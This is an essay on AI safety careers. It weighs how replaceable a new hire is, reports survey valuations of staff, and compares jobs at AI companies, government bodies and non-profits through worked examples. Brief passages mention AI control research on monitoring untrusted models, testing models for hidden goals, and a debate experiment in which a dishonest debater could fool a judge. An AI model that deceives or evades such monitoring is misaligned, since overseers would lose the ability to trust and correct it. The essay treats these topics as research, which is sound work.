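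These large sums puzzled people who saw the same organisations growing slowly and rejecting good applicants. In 80,000 Hours' *Recap* (2019), Todd thought it quite likely that the respondents were wrong. Most had thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. Losing a colleague is much easier to picture than how the organisation would adapt or what it could do with several million dollars. Respondents may also have forgotten that senior staff would get back the time they spent managing that person. Leaders also have an incentive to value their own recruits highly, although some may have given low figures to avoid discouraging donors.

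Even an accurate answer could mean several things. An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants has little use for more, so it would turn down a large donation to keep almost anyone. Its answer would then show that donors should give elsewhere, but not that its staff achieve an unusual amount. The respondents were also valuing people they had already selected and trained. If a hiring round takes $100,000 worth of senior staff time, an existing employee is worth $100,000 more than an equally good person the organisation still has to find, which is a reason for good employees to stay.

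80,000 Hours advised people not to rely on the exact figures when choosing a career, but still thought values in the millions were possible. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had about 25 employees and directed about $100 million a year, so someone who improved its recommendations by a few per cent could be worth millions of dollars over three years.

Another question from 2017 makes the shortage of people look much milder. The median leader thought that doubling the organisation's funding would let it do 28 per cent more good, and that doubling its pool of good applicants would let it do 40 per cent more. These answers correspond to output elasticities of about 0.36 and 0.49, so a given percentage increase in good applicants mattered only about 1.4 times as much as the same increase in funding. That ratio is surprisingly low for organisations whose leaders wanted millions of dollars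 to give up one colleague. It can't be compared directly with Google DeepMind's tenfold estimate, which compares staff with compute.

In Rethink Priorities' later *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 people at a meeting for leaders in effective altruism separately estimated how much compensation they would need to accept their second choice of candidate instead of their first, and how much they would need to leave the post empty. These are the two comparisons that matter for replaceability.

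| | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| To accept the second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| To leave the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

These averages correspond to V − W and V in the formula, so by this measure the second choice is worth about two thirds as much as the first. For the median respondent, an empty post was about five times as bad as taking the second choice for a junior job, and four times as bad for a senior one, which makes the second choice worth 75 to 80 per cent as much as the first. If W is 67 instead of 80 in the worked example, the hire's impact rises from 65 to 74.

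Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and some found these questions too difficult. Their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The median estimate of a second-choice junior candidate's value was only $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be about what it costs to make a hire. Some organisations may therefore be right to leave a junior post empty when their first choice turns it down.

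There don't seem to be any newer valuations for AI safety alone. 80,000 Hours' summary of its 2025 survey of AI safety leaders gave no money values. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) comes closest, with answers from 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk. Attendees broadly agreed that people were the binding constraint on AI safety. But when respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent included technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top.

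One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views. Even so, the answers suggest that a general shortage of people may not mean a shortage of researchers. They also fit the view of Kairos and Constellation that extra researchers outside the top tenth now add less than they used to.

### Why the next hire may add less than the last

A team that chooses its projects well starts with the best ones. If ten researchers have one project each, worth 100, 95, 90 and so on down to 55, the average project is worth 77.5, but the eleventh researcher gets one worth 50. How quickly the value falls depends on the work. It may fall slowly in a team like Google DeepMind's, which had a long list of useful tasks, and quickly in a small organisation built around one idea.

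Supervision can greatly reduce how much a new hire adds. 80,000 Hours gives an example in which each hire takes up a tenth of a manager's time, and that tenth is worth $100,000 a year. Three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. After subtracting the manager's time, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36 per cent more than the second, but adds five times as much.

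This makes the best candidate hard to replace. It also means that a person can be impossible to replace and still make no difference. If the weakest of the three were the only applicant, the post would stay empty without her, but hiring her wouldn't help the organisation. An employer that can't fill a post may be short of people worth supervising, so the shortage doesn't necessarily make someone who just meets its standard valuable.

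Larger teams also spend more time on coordination. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Experienced staff have to stop their own work to train the newcomers, some tasks can't be divided, and the number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other grows faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among 20.

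Suppose everyone loses half a per cent of their working time for each colleague they have. A 41st member of a team would have 80 per cent of her time left for her own work, but the other 40 would each lose another half a per cent, or 20 per cent of one person's time in total. The team would therefore gain 0.6 of a person's work. Once it had 100 members, another would add nothing. Real teams avoid much of this loss by splitting into groups that rarely need to consult each other, which is easier if their projects are separate than if everyone is changing the same model.

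Training newcomers takes colleagues' time only temporarily, but the loss can be severe if many people arrive at once. Google DeepMind's safety team warned that the marginal person could do harm if the team grew by more than 25 per cent in a short enough time. For example, suppose each newcomer does half a person's work in the first year, and the time each takes from colleagues rises by 2 per cent of a person's year with every newcomer, because the people who could answer questions are increasingly busy. Each newcomer then takes 10 per cent of a colleague's year if five arrive, and 40 per cent if 20 arrive.

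| Newcomers | Work they do | Colleagues' time they take | Net gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

In this example, 20 newcomers add no more in the first year than five do. Each of the last few makes the team less productive, even though the newcomers as a group make it more productive. Hiring 20 could still be right if they stay for several years, but it would be a mistake if the team had to finish something important within months.

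### How much better is the best candidate?

Large differences between researchers make a good hire harder to replace. 80,000 Hours mentions claims that researchers' output varies a hundredfold. That figure compares extremes, so it is of little use for estimating the difference between the top two candidates for a job. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* quotes Kyvik's 1989 study of Norwegian universities, which found that about 20 per cent of tenured academics produced half of all output, and the more productive half produced almost 85 per cent. Someone in the top fifth therefore produced on average about eight times as much as someone in the bottom half.

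The gap between the best applicant and the next depends on how quickly people become rarer as output rises. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* compares two possibilities. With a light tail, some people are very productive but almost none are extraordinary. With a heavy tail, a few people achieve many times what even excellent colleagues do. The table gives the expected output of the top two applicants in each case, where the average applicant's output is 1. It uses an exponential distribution for the light tail and, for the heavy tail, a Pareto distribution in which people become eight times rarer with each doubling of output.

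| Applicants | Light tail: best | Light tail: next | Heavy tail: best | Heavy tail: next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

With a light tail, the best applicant is ahead of the second-best by about one average applicant's output, however many people apply. With a heavy tail, that gap grows from 0.7 to 3 times the average applicant's output as the number of applicants rises from ten to 1,000. Winning a very competitive job could therefore be a sign that the winner is hard to replace. Todd said something similar in 2020: hundreds of applications don't mean that the top two candidates are equally good. He guessed that the top candidate might be twice as good as the second, but that would require an even heavier tail, in which people become only four times rarer each time output doubles.

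The Norwegian figures look more like the light tail. Under an exponential distribution, the top fifth would produce 52 per cent of the output and the top half 85 per cent, which is almost exactly what Kyvik found. Under the heavy tail in the table, they would produce 34 and 63 per cent. But two percentages can't show what the distribution looks like among the best one in a thousand. The value of research could also have a much heavier tail than the amount of it, because one method that the whole field adopts may be worth more than dozens of ordinary papers. Nobody has measured the shape of the distribution for AI safety.

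People deciding whether to apply also don't know how good they are compared with everyone else. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* works through the case of a software engineer who would have to stop donating while she looked for a safety job. In its heavy-tailed example, the field does best with about 11,600 people attempting such a switch, but individuals have reason to keep joining them until there are more than 178,000. Each person loses little by trying, but the lost donations from all the failed attempts add up. The inputs are invented, which affects the exact numbers but not the general problem.

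All these comparisons depend on employers being able to tell who is best. Open Philanthropy put candidates for research analyst roles through a long application process in 2018, but Muehlhauser wrote afterwards that in most cases the organisation had no good idea who would fit until about two months into an in-person trial. According to Todd, more than 100 applicants had very strong CVs, and the organisation tried out about 12 people and hired five. MATS's selection data similarly show that applications predict only a modest part of how mentors later rate fellows.

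Suppose the selection process explains a quarter of the variation in output among 100 applicants, and output follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the average. The applicant ranked first then produces on average 1.63 times as much as the average applicant, and the one ranked second produces 1.54 times as much. The second produces 94 per cent as much as the first, because much of the apparent difference between them is luck. If W is 94 in the earlier example, the hire's impact falls from 65 to 55.

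The leaders who valued their second choice at two thirds to four fifths of their first may therefore have been overconfident. But they may have been right if they had seen both candidates do the job in a long trial, or if their applicants differed more than this example assumes. An applicant hired after a CV check and two interviews has less reason to think she was far ahead of the runner-up than one hired after a three-month trial.

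### Hires who later supervise others

A junior hire may be worth much more in a few years than she is now. Suppose that for four years she does half as much as a full researcher, after subtracting her supervisor's time, and then does a full researcher's work. Suppose also that she has a 50 per cent chance of then supervising two juniors, each of whom adds half a researcher's work a year. Over eight years she can expect to add six years of research herself and two more through her juniors. Those two years count only if the juniors would otherwise have had no supervisor, which is plausible while organisations are turning away good applicants because senior staff have no time.

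The leaders Rethink Priorities surveyed thought most of a hire's value came later or elsewhere. On average, they put the lifetime value to the community of someone like their typical junior hire at about $2 million, compared with $272,222 for filling the junior post itself. Some of that later value may come from jobs in which the hire is again replaceable, so it would be wrong to simply add it to the hire's counterfactual impact.

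People who think AI safety is urgent should give later benefits less weight. In the 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours, the median respondent valued a good hire as much as two equally good hires two years later. This implies each year's delay reduces a person's value by about 29 per cent, although 80,000 Hours put little trust in the answers. At that rate, the supervision the junior later gives others makes up about a seventh of her total value over eight years, instead of a quarter.

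A junior hire may also have little time to supervise others once trained. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median respondent gave even odds that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs that existed in 2025. A junior who starts in 2027 and trains for four years would have about two years as a supervisor before then.

On the same assumptions, an experienced person who can supervise two juniors from the start would add two researchers' worth of work a year, four times as much as a junior in training. In Rethink Priorities' survey, the median leader also valued senior hires four to five times as much as junior ones. But someone with that much experience has probably left useful work to take the job, so the net gain is smaller by the difference she would have made there.

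## Should a new hire join an AI company, a government body or a non-profit?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the risks of AI for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then left for Anthropic in late 2025. Less than a year later, Joe Benton explained why he was leaving Anthropic for METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Both think that advanced AI could end humanity's future and that competition pushes companies to take too much risk. They moved in opposite directions mainly because they wanted to do different jobs.

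### What only a company can do

Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest force in making AI systems safer on a technical level. Outsiders can design a safeguard for Gemini, but only Google's staff can build it into the model or the software around it.

Some research also needs access that outsiders rarely have. A forum post, *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, gives three examples: checking a new model for specific dangerous abilities, building models with deliberate faults to test safety techniques on, and learning to supervise models more capable than people.

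Farquhar and Shah add that Google's reputation for responsibility gives its actions more effect on policy than the same actions by other AI companies. They also think it plausible that much of their team's research, which includes the first set of tests for dangerous capabilities, would not have been done by anyone else. Both claims come from a recruitment notice, and the second is about the whole team, not any one member.

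People can also influence a company's models without working there. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control. Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its AI systems, but Redwood contributed ways to judge how well the monitoring works, including a distinction between models that a company can trust to do the checking and models it can't. Shah expected arguments of this type to be the main case that Gemini is safe for Google to use internally, at least in the medium term. A small non-profit therefore changed how a very large company approaches safety, although Google's staff still had to put the ideas into practice.

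### Carlsmith's reasons and doubts

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write its constitution, the document that describes the character and behaviour it wants from Claude. He took seriously the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, which better wording would do little to prevent. But he thought that a system could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, much as King Midas got exactly what he wished for. The document might also affect other risks, such as people misusing AI to gain power. The work suited his background, and he wanted to see first-hand the problems he had been writing about from a distance.

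He was not sure he had chosen correctly. His doubts are more useful to others than his reasons for going, because they depend less on his particular job.

The most basic doubt about joining Anthropic is that the company may do more harm than good by intensifying the race to build powerful AI. Carlsmith thought it did more good than harm, because it was unusually likely to set a good example, share evidence of danger and support regulation. But he was less confident of this than he wanted to be. He also thought a person can do good inside a harmful organisation, so Anthropic's overall effect would not settle whether he should work there.

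People who want to slow AI down may be better off working outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist a slowdown. Carlsmith, who supports a slowdown, replied that somebody also has to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe, and that companies can help bring one about by publishing credible evidence of danger.

Carlsmith had a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people. If they all work in one place, they may start to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and other organisations have too few skilled people. He accepted that he was making this worse.

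He also worried about his independence. Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there, and could write about anything else if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing his shares lose value. He also published his disagreements with the company so that nobody would think he approved of everything it did because he had taken the job.

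A well-known writer can negotiate such terms more easily than a graduate with one offer. Still, events in September 2026 suggest that senior safety staff at Anthropic can speak quite freely. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed with much of Coxon's criticism and stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI much more capable than any person). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, posted similar warnings in a personal capacity. Outsiders can't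 tell what more junior colleagues decided not to post.

### Why Benton and Irving left companies

Benton, who used to report to Hubinger, shares his fears. Benton says many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may be taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

Benton thinks that just keeping AI progress at its present pace could help a great deal. Companies that agreed to hold back together might break competition law, so they would need legal protection, which takes political will. He doubts that the will can develop while only the companies can see how capable their newest systems are. He therefore wants them to disclose more, report dangerous incidents, meet minimum safety standards and let independent organisations check that they do. He went to METR to help show that such checks are possible, which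 an employee of the company being checked can't do credibly.

The weak point in this plan is access, since METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it in the 2026 study. But Benton may be more useful to METR than an equally able researcher who has never worked at an AI company, because he knows what such a company records and what to ask for. A few years at a company can make someone more useful outside it, if they leave. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* lists the experience as one of the main advantages of these jobs, and financial and social incentives among the drawbacks.

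Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before leaving for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2023. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination over AI was important and short of resources. He thought at the time that he was giving up technical safety research, because most of the research he valued would be easier to do at a company. By 2026, in *Reflections on AISI*, he was calling this "a bad take". Work that needs full-scale training or complete access to the newest models is easier to do at a company, but people there easily come to believe that such work matters most. Irving thinks that this belief, together with company culture and some groupthink, leads them to try a fairly narrow range of methods.

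He also found that technical advice could reach policymakers quickly. Within days of arriving, he was helping to get the details right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

Irving left AISI in 2026 for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, the alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving funded. He told 80,000 Hours in August that companies mainly learn about future AI by studying the most advanced models they can build. Resolution would add mathematical theory and small experiments to reveal problems that may appear only once AI exceeds human ability. He wanted to try many approaches because he considered each one a long shot.

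The value of such work depends on whether Shah or Irving is right. Shah thinks researchers can make progress by fixing what goes wrong in today's models and looking perhaps a year ahead. If he is right, most of them should work where today's models are. Irving expects a sharp change once AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, so methods that work now could fail then. He gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022 that was trained to answer factual questions without being racist. When its developers also trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, and one old model is weak evidence about much stronger ones. Even so, anyone who shares his view should want more people working on ideas that the companies are neglecting.

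Some of those ideas don't need a frontier model. Beth Barnes, now METR's chief executive, once ran experiments for Irving at OpenAI in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake. Companies hope to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which could fail in the same way. Irving says nobody has a good solution.

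### Senior posts with no equivalent

In July 2026, Irving argued that filling a unique senior post at a non-profit or government body can matter more than joining a company as one of many equals. Suppose a research director makes a team of 30 people 10 per cent more productive than the next candidate would. That is worth three extra researchers, which is more than most people could add by joining a company team of 100. If the improvement is only 2 per cent, it is worth 0.6 of a researcher, and the company may be the better choice. A bad appointment to a unique post can also do more harm, since a director who picks the wrong projects can waste the work of all 30 people.

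Governments may have such posts without having many others. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and says it needs "top talent" for an urgent mission, but its careers page listed no open technical roles in March 2026. Around the time he left, Irving was encouraging experienced research directors to get in touch, so a strong candidate may be able to get an unadvertised post. Some AISI jobs require security vetting, which usually means at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest clearance, so someone who already qualifies is harder to replace than an equally good researcher who has just arrived.

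Governments also need advice from experts whom AI companies don't employ. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe colleagues leaving Stanford and other universities for AI companies, which they call the "Silicon Tower". Company staff use models that are months ahead of anything the public can see. Chandar and Frazier fear that if the experts all join these companies, society will lose the knowledge it needs to govern what they build. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that safety research has also moved from universities to non-profits, which have more money and can act faster. A professor who joins METR therefore strengthens independent research there but weakens it at the university.

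Someone from outside a company occasionally gains formal power over it. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a US government adviser and founder of a non-profit, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. These seats are too rare to plan a career around, and Christiano had worked at OpenAI years earlier.

### Do safety staff strengthen the companies they worry about?

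Some critics think that safety researchers should not work at AI companies. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can inspire others to build them. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT a success.

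The harm a safety researcher does by speeding up AI progress depends on how many people already determine its pace. Suppose there are 5,000, and 1 per cent more of them would speed progress up by 0.55 per cent, as in Greenblatt's formula. One extra person working for a year would then bring dangerous AI about an hour closer. If 1,100 people work on safety, together they lose 12 per cent of a person-year. A safety researcher whose work helps products half as much as a product researcher's would cancel about 6 per cent of her contribution. If only 500 people determine the pace, she would cancel about 60 per cent.

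Safety staff may also help a company to recruit other employees. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic benefited most when AI professionals turned away from companies they considered reckless, and Leike was not the first leader to move there from OpenAI. With 5,000 people setting the pace of AI development, a company would have to attract about eight who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry to cancel out one safety researcher's work. Many of the people Fortune described were choosing between AI companies, so Anthropic mostly gained people who would otherwise have worked for a rival. Respected safety staff could do more damage if their presence persuaded lawmakers that a company needed less regulation, but nobody seems to have measured that effect.

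People who defend working at AI companies usually argue that a company with no safety staff would be more dangerous. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from a company that gave them very little support, and that every major AI developer should have some. If the value of a safety team rises with the square root of its size, the eleventh member adds about three times as much as the 101st. A researcher would then do more good at a company with ten safety staff than at one with 100, unless managers at the first are less than about a third as likely to act on her work.

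By 2026 Shlegeris had less faith in this approach and put more weight on getting companies to give up more for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how employees might do this. If a company badly wants to keep them, they can threaten to leave, openly or by implication, and the company may make concessions up to some limit. Employees who understand the risks can then ask for the measures that do the most for safety, whereas a company under pressure from people who don't understand the risks will do whatever satisfies those people. Suppose a company is willing to delay a release by five days and has three options.

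| Measure | Delay | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | 2 days | 4% |
| Testing the model for hidden goals | 3 days | 3% |
| Publishing a long safety report | 5 days | 1% |

Well-informed staff would ask for monitoring and testing, which together remove 7 per cent of the risk. A company that mainly wants to calm its critics might instead publish the report, which removes 1 per cent. A safety researcher can be useful even when others apply the pressure, because she knows what to ask for. Her own threat to resign will work only if the company would struggle to replace her.

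Some evidence suggests that employees can influence companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff at frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response. But the companies were also investigating serious incidents, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model. In a piece published by Brookings, a venture capitalist argues that the people who build AI may have more power than their chief executives. His examples, which include open letters and resistance to military contracts, show that staff are willing to protest but not how often they succeed.

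The best evidence would be company records, which could show how often an objection from safety staff changed a model or delayed its release, and whether the company would have done the same without them. If their objections almost never make a difference, the critics are probably right, because the staff are lending their reputations to decisions they don't affect. It would also help to know how often product teams adopt methods from safety research, and how soon they would have found them anyway.

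Resignations can also show what safety staff contribute to a company. If its safeguards fall behind its rivals' after they leave, they were probably making a difference. If the company finds it harder to recruit or regulators become more suspicious of it, they were also lending it credibility. Both effects are small for an applicant whom the company could easily replace, since someone similar would do the same research and lend the same credibility.

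### A junior researcher

A 25-year-old who has completed a fellowship might have offers from Google DeepMind's safety team, AISI and a non-profit with ten staff. Each employer probably had other good applicants, so she will make only a modest difference in her first few years wherever she goes.

Supervision should matter most to a new hire. Suppose she does half a researcher's work until she can work independently. If good supervision gets her there in two years instead of four, she does seven years' worth of research in her first eight years, rather than six years' worth. That is a bigger gain than she would get from an employer whose projects were 10 per cent more valuable, and she could start supervising others two years sooner.

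AISI's *Software Engineer*, an advertisement for engineers from junior level upwards, promised coaching from a manager and technical leads. Irving wrote that few places offer someone early in a career a better mix of public service, advanced research and mentoring than AISI, though he was encouraging people to apply. Farquhar and Shah encourage their staff at Google DeepMind to advise outside researchers, many of whom now work full time on safety at other organisations. A new hire might therefore be able to get advice from that team without joining it. Before choosing, she should ask each employer how many hours a week her supervisor would have for her, and check the answer with recent recruits.

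The new hire should give less weight to her influence over the employer. A company is unlikely to delay a release because a junior researcher threatens to resign, and she will probably pick up more of her colleagues' views than they will of hers. How well the work suits her matters more, since someone who enjoys theory may learn little from a year of fixing Gemini's monitoring software. If the fit and supervision are equally good at all three, the small non-profit is a reasonable choice, because it is the most likely to have had no other suitable candidate. If her only other option is a product team, any of the three jobs would do more for safety.

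### A senior engineer

An engineer with 12 years' experience with large software systems needs much less supervision, so the choice of employer matters more. If she already works on Gemini, moving to Google DeepMind's safety team may well be her best option. The team increasingly needs people who can get safeguards into the model. She knows the software and the colleagues who have to approve changes, and much of that knowledge would be useless at a non-profit. Google would also find her hard to replace, which gives her some influence.

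The choice is harder for an engineer from outside the AI industry. Suppose her work would be worth 100 at a company and 80 at a non-profit. Without her, the company would transfer one of its own engineers, who contributes nothing to safety now and would do work worth 85, so she adds only 15 there. If the non-profit's post would otherwise stay empty, as some of METR's might, she adds 80 there. The company is then the better choice only if its post has more than a 76 per cent chance of staying empty without her.

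This assumes that the non-profit's work gets used. If companies and governments ignore half of it, so that her work there is worth 40, the threshold falls to 29 per cent. She should ask the non-profit which of its tools or findings a company has adopted, and ask the company which safeguards its safety team has put into use in the past year. A government job could be better than both if she has the residence history for a post that few engineers can take. AISI pays its technical staff an allowance on top of basic salary, so she should compare total pay.

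### An experienced manager

A manager with 15 years' experience and no background in AI would probably be one of hundreds at Google or Anthropic, but at a growing non-profit she might be the only person who has done the job before. MATS had about 45 employees in 2026 and no dedicated human resources staff, according to MATS's *Head of People*. It was also looking for a chief operating officer, and MATS's *Recruiting Lead* mentions plans to fill more than 40 roles within a year. If she filled 40 posts an average of two months sooner than the next candidate would have, MATS would gain 80 months of work, or nearly seven years.

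But the next candidate might do almost as well, since Kidd had not noticed a lack of qualified applicants for operations jobs at MATS. She could make a bigger difference at an organisation that fewer people have heard of. Experienced managers make this move. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety (2026), a non-profit, announced that Phil Lau, a former Google executive who had spent nearly two decades helping organisations grow, had become its vice president of operations.

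Her lack of background in AI matters more for the most senior posts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* describes a job that combines running the organisation with setting out a vision for a research field whose basic ideas may have to change. Someone who has managed hundreds of people could run the organisation well and still choose the wrong research. An operations role under a director who knows the field would be a safer choice, and she could still give senior researchers more time to supervise juniors.

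A government body would suit a candidate better if she already knows how the civil service hires people and spends money. In a company's safety team, she would need enough technical knowledge to judge when a project is in trouble. Any safety job also has to do more good than what she would give up, such as running a hospital department well or earning enough to donate a large sum. A few weeks of paid work for one of these organisations would help her judge this before she resigns.
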